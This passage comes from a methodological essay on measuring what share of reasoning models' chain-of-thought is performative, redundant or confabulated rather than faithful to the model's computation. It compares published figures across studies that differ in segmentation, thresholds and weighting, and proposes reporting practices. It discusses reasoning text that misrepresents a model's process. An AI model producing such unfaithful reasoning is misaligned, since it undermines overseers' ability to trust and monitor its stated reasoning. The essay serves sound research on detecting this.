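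The threshold is also unclear. The main text describes a high score as one above average, while the appendix gives the 80th percentile as the default. Applying that percentile within each trace would give about 20% of tokens high scores in every trace, but the reported shares range from 12% to 89%. Even with a clear threshold, the score would measure only attention. A step can attract attention at the end of a trace because it restates the answer, whether or not the model had already settled on it.

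### What a token share says about cost

Every token takes computation to generate, so the number of tokens indicates how much computation a model used much better than the number of steps does. Min and colleagues used token counts to estimate how much reasoning comes after a model first reaches its answer. They tested five reasoning models on five mathematics and science benchmarks. After each step, they had the model give a trial answer, and they looked for the first step at which this matched the model's final answer. Depending on the model, 41% to 52% of the tokens came after that step.

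Stopping the model at exactly that point would produce the same answer with roughly half the tokens. The result still depends slightly on segmentation, because Min and colleagues take a trial answer only at the end of each step. They join short paragraphs into steps of about 200 to 1,000 characters, so they may detect the match up to one step late. This delay makes little difference in a trace of many thousands of tokens.

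Nobody knows the final answer in advance, so a stopping method can't save this much without risk. PUMA reduced token use by an average of 26.2% across the five models, counting the tokens used for its own trial answers, and kept accuracy about the same.

Min and colleagues also tested simpler stopping rules, whose errors show why the rest is hard to save. One rule stops the model when it is more than 95% confident in its trial answer. When this rule first triggered, the trial answer was wrong 44% of the time on average. Another rule stops the model after three identical trial answers in a row, and the answer was wrong 64% of the time. If the model had kept going, it would have reached the correct answer in 42% of the wrong stops under the first rule and 55% under the second.

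Repetition in the text is not a reliable signal either. Zhai and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 when two consecutive steps ended with the same number. This removed 68% of the words on MATH-500, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5%, because the model often restates an intermediate result before it does the final calculation.

### Why it isn't a performative share

Min and colleagues describe the model as already committed after the first matching trial answer, but their rule doesn't require the match to last. It counts all the text after the first match as redundant, including any part where the trial answer changes. Requiring the trial answer to stay the same until the end could only lower the 41–52% figure.

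Some early matches will also be luck, especially on GPQA-Diamond, where every question has four options. A model that had not committed to any answer and guessed at random after each of its first four steps would match its eventual answer at least once 68% of the time.

It can be hard to interpret what a model writes once it can answer correctly. In one of Zhai and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-R1 had to find the domain of log *x*². It could give the correct answer after the first of its 86 steps, so the redundancy was 98.8%. In the other 85 steps, it derived the result again in several ways and went over possible bases for the logarithm and other readings of the question. Some of this may be performative, but some may reflect uncertainty about what the question meant, even though the model could already answer one reading of it correctly.

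Later text can also change the answer. Caldarella and colleagues found that Qwen3 reached the correct answer at some point in 91.7% of attempts at AIME 2025 problems but finished with it in only 58.3%, so it lost a correct answer in a third of attempts. Across their experiments, the chance that a model was still correct fell to about 20% after roughly 100 more steps. Only long traces continue for that many steps, so many of them probably come from hard problems. Still, text that turns a right answer into a wrong one clearly isn't decorative, and the model can't have been firmly committed to the right answer before that text.

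Even when studies all count tokens or words, they differ in how they handle traces where the model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one. Suppose a model could first give the correct answer at token 200 of a 1,000-token trace, but switches at token 800 to the wrong answer it finally gives. Caldarella and colleagues measure from the first correct answer, so 80% of the trace comes after the boundary. Min and colleagues place the boundary at the first match with the final answer, so only 20% comes after it. Zhai and colleagues would leave the trace out because it ends with a wrong answer.

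## Can published fractions be compared?

Fractions from different studies usually can't be compared, because the studies made different choices about what to count and how. The table lists those choices for ten published figures.

| Figure | Unit | Source of labels | Threshold | Denominator | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues: about 35% decorative (Kimi-K2.6, MATH) | Sentence | Altered text and the model's confidence | Score of at most 0.005 | All sentences | By step, apparently averaged over traces |
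| Li and colleagues: 61.9% agreement | Piece ending at a line break, sentence end or marker word | Logit lens compared with the text | Probability above 0.3 | All steps | By step, then equally over 63 pairs of model and benchmark |
| Li and colleagues: 58.0% confabulated | The same | Five mismatch detectors | Probability change below 0.02 | 168,302 detections | Each detection once |
| Li and colleagues: 30.9% confabulated | The same | The same | The same | Steps in 314 traces with confabulated steps | By step, averaged over traces |
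| Zhai and colleagues: 61.3% to 92.5% redundant | Paragraph or marker-word piece of at least 12 words | Forced answering | First correct answer | Steps in correct traces | By step, averaged over traces |
| Basu and Chakraborty: 87.5% necessary (o4-mini, GSM8K) | Sentence of at least 15 characters | Deletion | Any change of answer | Sentences in traces with two or more | By step |
| Boppana and colleagues: 0.417 (DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux) | Paragraph | Probe and text monitor | None | None (a difference between slopes) | Averaged over questions and 5% bins |
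| Du and colleagues: 1.8% consequential | Paragraph | Repeated continuations | 95% probability of an effect above 10 points | All steps | By step |
| Min and colleagues: 41% to 52% after the first match | Piece of about 200 to 1,000 characters | Forced answering | First match with the final answer | All tokens | By token |
| Parekh and Goyal: 2.9% faithful (tool use) | Whole trace | Probe | No flagged block | All traces | Each trace once |

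No two figures from different studies match in every column, but some of the differences are small. For example, the 61.9% average gives each pair of model and benchmark equal weight, so 60 traces from the planning benchmark ProsQA can count as much as 300 from MATH-500. Weighting each pair by its number of traces would give about 64%.

The threshold can matter far more. Zhao and colleagues found that only 6.4% of the steps a distilled 7-billion-parameter model wrote on AIME problems had a "true thinking" score above 0.3. With 0.3 as the cutoff, about 94% of the steps would count as decorative.

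### Two comparisons that don't work

The readout and the text agree at 61.9% of steps and so disagree at 38.1%. That is close to the 35% of Kimi-K2.6's steps classed as decorative, and a reader might conclude that two methods had independently found that over a third of reasoning is for show.

However, the two figures describe different properties. In the pen example, a third of the sentences are probably decorative, but there is no mismatch. The models and tasks also differ. Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, solved mathematics problems, while Li and colleagues tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven benchmarks, including logic and science questions.

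Using the same model and benchmark wouldn't be enough to make published fractions comparable. Li and colleagues report 63.3% agreement for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500, and Zhai and colleagues report 61.3% redundancy for the same model and benchmark. The similarity means little, because checks written after the correct answer count as redundant and usually raise agreement. To compare such measures, researchers would have to apply both to the same steps and report how often a step gets both labels.

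The second comparison is between two studies that used nearly the same test. Both deleted one step at a time from GSM8K solutions and checked whether the answer changed, and both tested Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Zhai and colleagues found that 4.4% of steps were critical for the 7-billion-parameter model, while Basu and Chakraborty found that 91.3% were critical for the 32-billion-parameter model.

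The two studies' methods differ too much to conclude that the larger model depends 20 times as much on its reasoning. Zhai and colleagues used only correct traces, and they describe a judge that gives the answer after each deletion. Basu and Chakraborty had the model itself answer and included traces with wrong answers. They took the last number in each response as the answer, so a response that ended with some other number would count as a changed answer. Step size is an unlikely explanation for the gap, because the first study used larger steps, and deleting more text would usually change more answers.

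### What can be compared

Comparisons are safest within one study, with one segmentation rule and one model. Boppana and colleagues used a language model to mark the paragraphs where DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. On MMLU-Redux, there were 0.020 of these turning points per paragraph in traces where the probe's confidence was high throughout, and 0.045 in the other traces. Both groups of traces come from the same model on the same benchmark, so a difference in formatting probably doesn't explain the gap.

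Comparing two tasks is slightly riskier, because a model may put equations on separate lines in mathematics and write long paragraphs about history. Comparing two models is riskier still, even when a study treats them identically. GPT-OSS had 0.089 turning points per paragraph on MMLU-Redux, against 0.038 for DeepSeek-R1. Boppana and colleagues note that GPT-OSS wrote fewer steps, but they don't report the length of its paragraphs. If its paragraphs were about 2.3 times as long as DeepSeek-R1's, the two models would have the same rate per token.

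Changing which model gives the forced answers can reverse a ranking. In Zhai and colleagues' MATH-500 results, Qwen3-30B-Thinking is more redundant than DeepSeek-R1 when each model answers from its own traces, but less redundant (31.0% versus 58.2%) when GPT-4o-mini answers from both models' traces.

Models should also be compared on the same problems. Zhai and colleagues excluded wrong answers, which left 347 of DeepSeek-R1's 450 MATH-500 traces but only 261 of the distilled 7-billion-parameter model's. Harder problems have lower redundancy, so excluding more of them makes the smaller model look more redundant. Basu and Chakraborty kept only responses with at least two sentences, which were about half of GPT-OSS-120B's answers to medical questions and a fifth of Qwen3.5-397B's sentiment answers. These responses may not be typical of those models.

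### How formatting can look like faithfulness

Suppose two models each write 300 tokens of necessary calculation followed by 300 tokens of performative checking. They differ only in where they put blank lines:

| | Calculation | Checking | Performative steps | Performative tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 paragraphs of 60 tokens | 10 paragraphs of 30 tokens | 10 of 15 (67%) | 50% |
| Model B | 10 paragraphs of 30 tokens | 2 paragraphs of 150 tokens | 2 of 12 (17%) | 50% |

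Model A looks four times as performative as Model B, although the models divide their text equally between calculation and checking.

Step counts also limit the scores Zhai and colleagues can report. On GSM8K, the distilled 7-billion-parameter model averaged 5.5 steps per trace and QwQ-32B averaged 23. Their definition requires at least one step, so the maximum score is 82% for a trace of 5.5 steps and 96% for one of 23. The models scored 67.5% and 92.5%. The maximums differ by 14 points and the scores by 25, so step count could account for much of the gap. For traces this short, absolute length does confound the ratio, although Zhai and colleagues say it doesn't.

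Counts per trace have a similar problem. Li and colleagues report 24.2 mismatches per trace for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 14.7 for the version trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, which is 39% fewer. But the share of steps where the readout and text disagreed fell only from 49.9% to 44.3%, a relative fall of 11%. Most of the fall in mismatches per trace must come from something else, such as fewer steps per trace or fewer detectors responding to each step.

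The way models write their answers may also matter. In the same study, agreement on the knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro is 0.90 to 0.92 for four models and 0.13 to 0.25 for the other five. This gap looks more like a difference in how the program recognises answers than a difference in reasoning, although the study doesn't test this. In the main comparison between 32-billion-parameter models, the DeepSeek-trained version has 0.106 lower agreement on average, but the difference shrinks to 0.012 when MMLU-Pro is excluded.

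Researchers can check for formatting effects by replacing every line break with a space and splitting both models' traces into sentences, or by splitting the traces into 50-token windows. If the difference between the models disappears, formatting probably caused it. Both methods divide traces more crudely than paragraph breaks do, so a difference that only shrinks is harder to interpret.

### A reporting procedure

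Researchers could make their fractions much easier to compare by following a few steps:

1. Store the position of each step's first and last character in the original trace, together with its label. Other researchers can then recount the tokens, merge steps or find exactly which text a label covers.
2. Publish the segmentation code, including any filters and minimum lengths. If a language model cuts the traces, publish its prompt and its output, since a second run may place the boundaries differently. The program that extracts answers should be public too, because a mistake in it can badly distort the results, as it did at first in Basu and Chakraborty's study.
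3. Report the number of steps per trace and their length in tokens, separately for each model, task and label. Medians and ranges are useful because a few steps can be extremely long.
4. Give both the step-weighted and the token-weighted fraction, and say whether each one pools all steps or averages over traces.
5. Cut a random subsample of traces, perhaps 50, with a clearly different rule, and repeat the whole measurement. If the main unit is the paragraph, the second could be the sentence. Changing a minimum length from 12 words to 18 is too small a change to test the unit.
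6. State the rule for mixed steps before labelling begins, and report how many steps it affected.

The fifth item takes the most work. For a readout, researchers may only need to take new readings from stored activations, but for a causal test, they have to alter the new steps and run the model again. Using a subsample reduces this work and allows a direct comparison, because both rules are applied to the same traces.

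An invented result in this form might read: "64% of paragraphs and 58% of tokens are performative, averaged over 200 traces with a median of 90 paragraphs. On 50 of these traces, 66% of paragraphs and 61% of sentences are performative." Readers can see that switching from paragraphs to sentences on the same traces lowered the fraction by five percentage points.

### How much information do 5,000 steps contain?

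Steps from the same trace tend to resemble each other. For example, one trace may consist mostly of checks because the problem was easy, while another has almost none. A hundred steps from one trace therefore give less information about a model than a hundred steps from different traces.

The within-trace correlation measures this resemblance. It is 0 if steps in the same trace are no more alike than steps in different traces, and 1 if every step in a trace has the same label. For traces of *m* steps with correlation *r*, the design effect is:

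design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

Dividing the number of steps by the design effect gives the number of independent steps that would carry the same information. With 50 traces of 100 steps and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so the 5,000 steps are equivalent to about 459 independent ones. If half the steps are performative, the 95% margin of error is about 4.6 percentage points, compared with 1.4 if all 5,000 steps were independent. At a correlation of 0.5, the 5,000 steps would be equivalent to only 99 independent ones.

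Using smaller steps barely makes the measured fraction more precise. If every step were split in two and the correlation between steps within a trace stayed at 0.1, the resulting 10,000 steps would be equivalent to 478 independent ones. Collecting another 50 traces would also give 10,000 steps, but these would be equivalent to 917 independent ones.

Li and colleagues compared the types of mismatch in two 7-billion-parameter models using an ordinary chi-squared test, which assumes independent observations. The test covered 35,309 detections and gave a p-value below 10⁻²⁴. But each model had only about 1,500 traces, with nearly 12 detections per trace, and detections from the same trace may be correlated. A correlation of 0.1 would roughly double the variance and raise the p-value to about 10⁻¹¹. The difference would still be significant, but a weaker result might not be.

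The simplest remedy is to resample whole traces. A program draws 50 traces at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, keeps all the steps in each, and recalculates the fraction. After 10,000 repetitions, the interval is the range covering the middle 95% of the results. This also works when traces differ in length, which the formula above doesn't account for.

If a model solved each problem several times, the program should resample problems and keep all the traces for each problem together. Zhai and colleagues did this because they had three attempts per problem. A comparison of two models on the same problems should also keep both models' traces for each problem together.

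Intervals computed by resampling don't include uncertainty about the method. Zhai and colleagues give an interval of 66.9% to 71.1% for DeepSeek-R1's redundancy on MATH-500, but their check of minimum step lengths produced values of about 76%, well outside that interval.

### Should everyone use the same unit?

Differences in step size are one common reason why studies can't be compared. If every study reported results by sentence, readers could at least rule out step size when two fractions differed. A standard unit would be especially useful for causal tests, because knowing the effect of deleting each sentence in a paragraph isn't enough to calculate the effect of deleting the whole paragraph.

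But a shared rule for dividing reasoning into steps doesn't guarantee that the steps are equivalent. One model may put a whole derivation in a sentence, while another's sentence may be only "Hmm". A standard would also have to cover equations, code and lists, and it could become less suitable as models change how they write.

The better unit also depends on the purpose. Someone looking for a suspect claim needs sentences or clauses, because a label on a long paragraph leaves too much text to search. Someone estimating how much compute unnecessary reasoning uses should count tokens. Someone checking whether an argument supports its conclusion may need to judge the trace as one block, since an argument can fail even when every sentence looks reasonable.

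Each study should probably choose its main unit to suit its purpose and also report sentence-level results on a subsample. Other researchers could then compare the sentence-level results, even when a study of token costs or whole arguments uses a different main unit.
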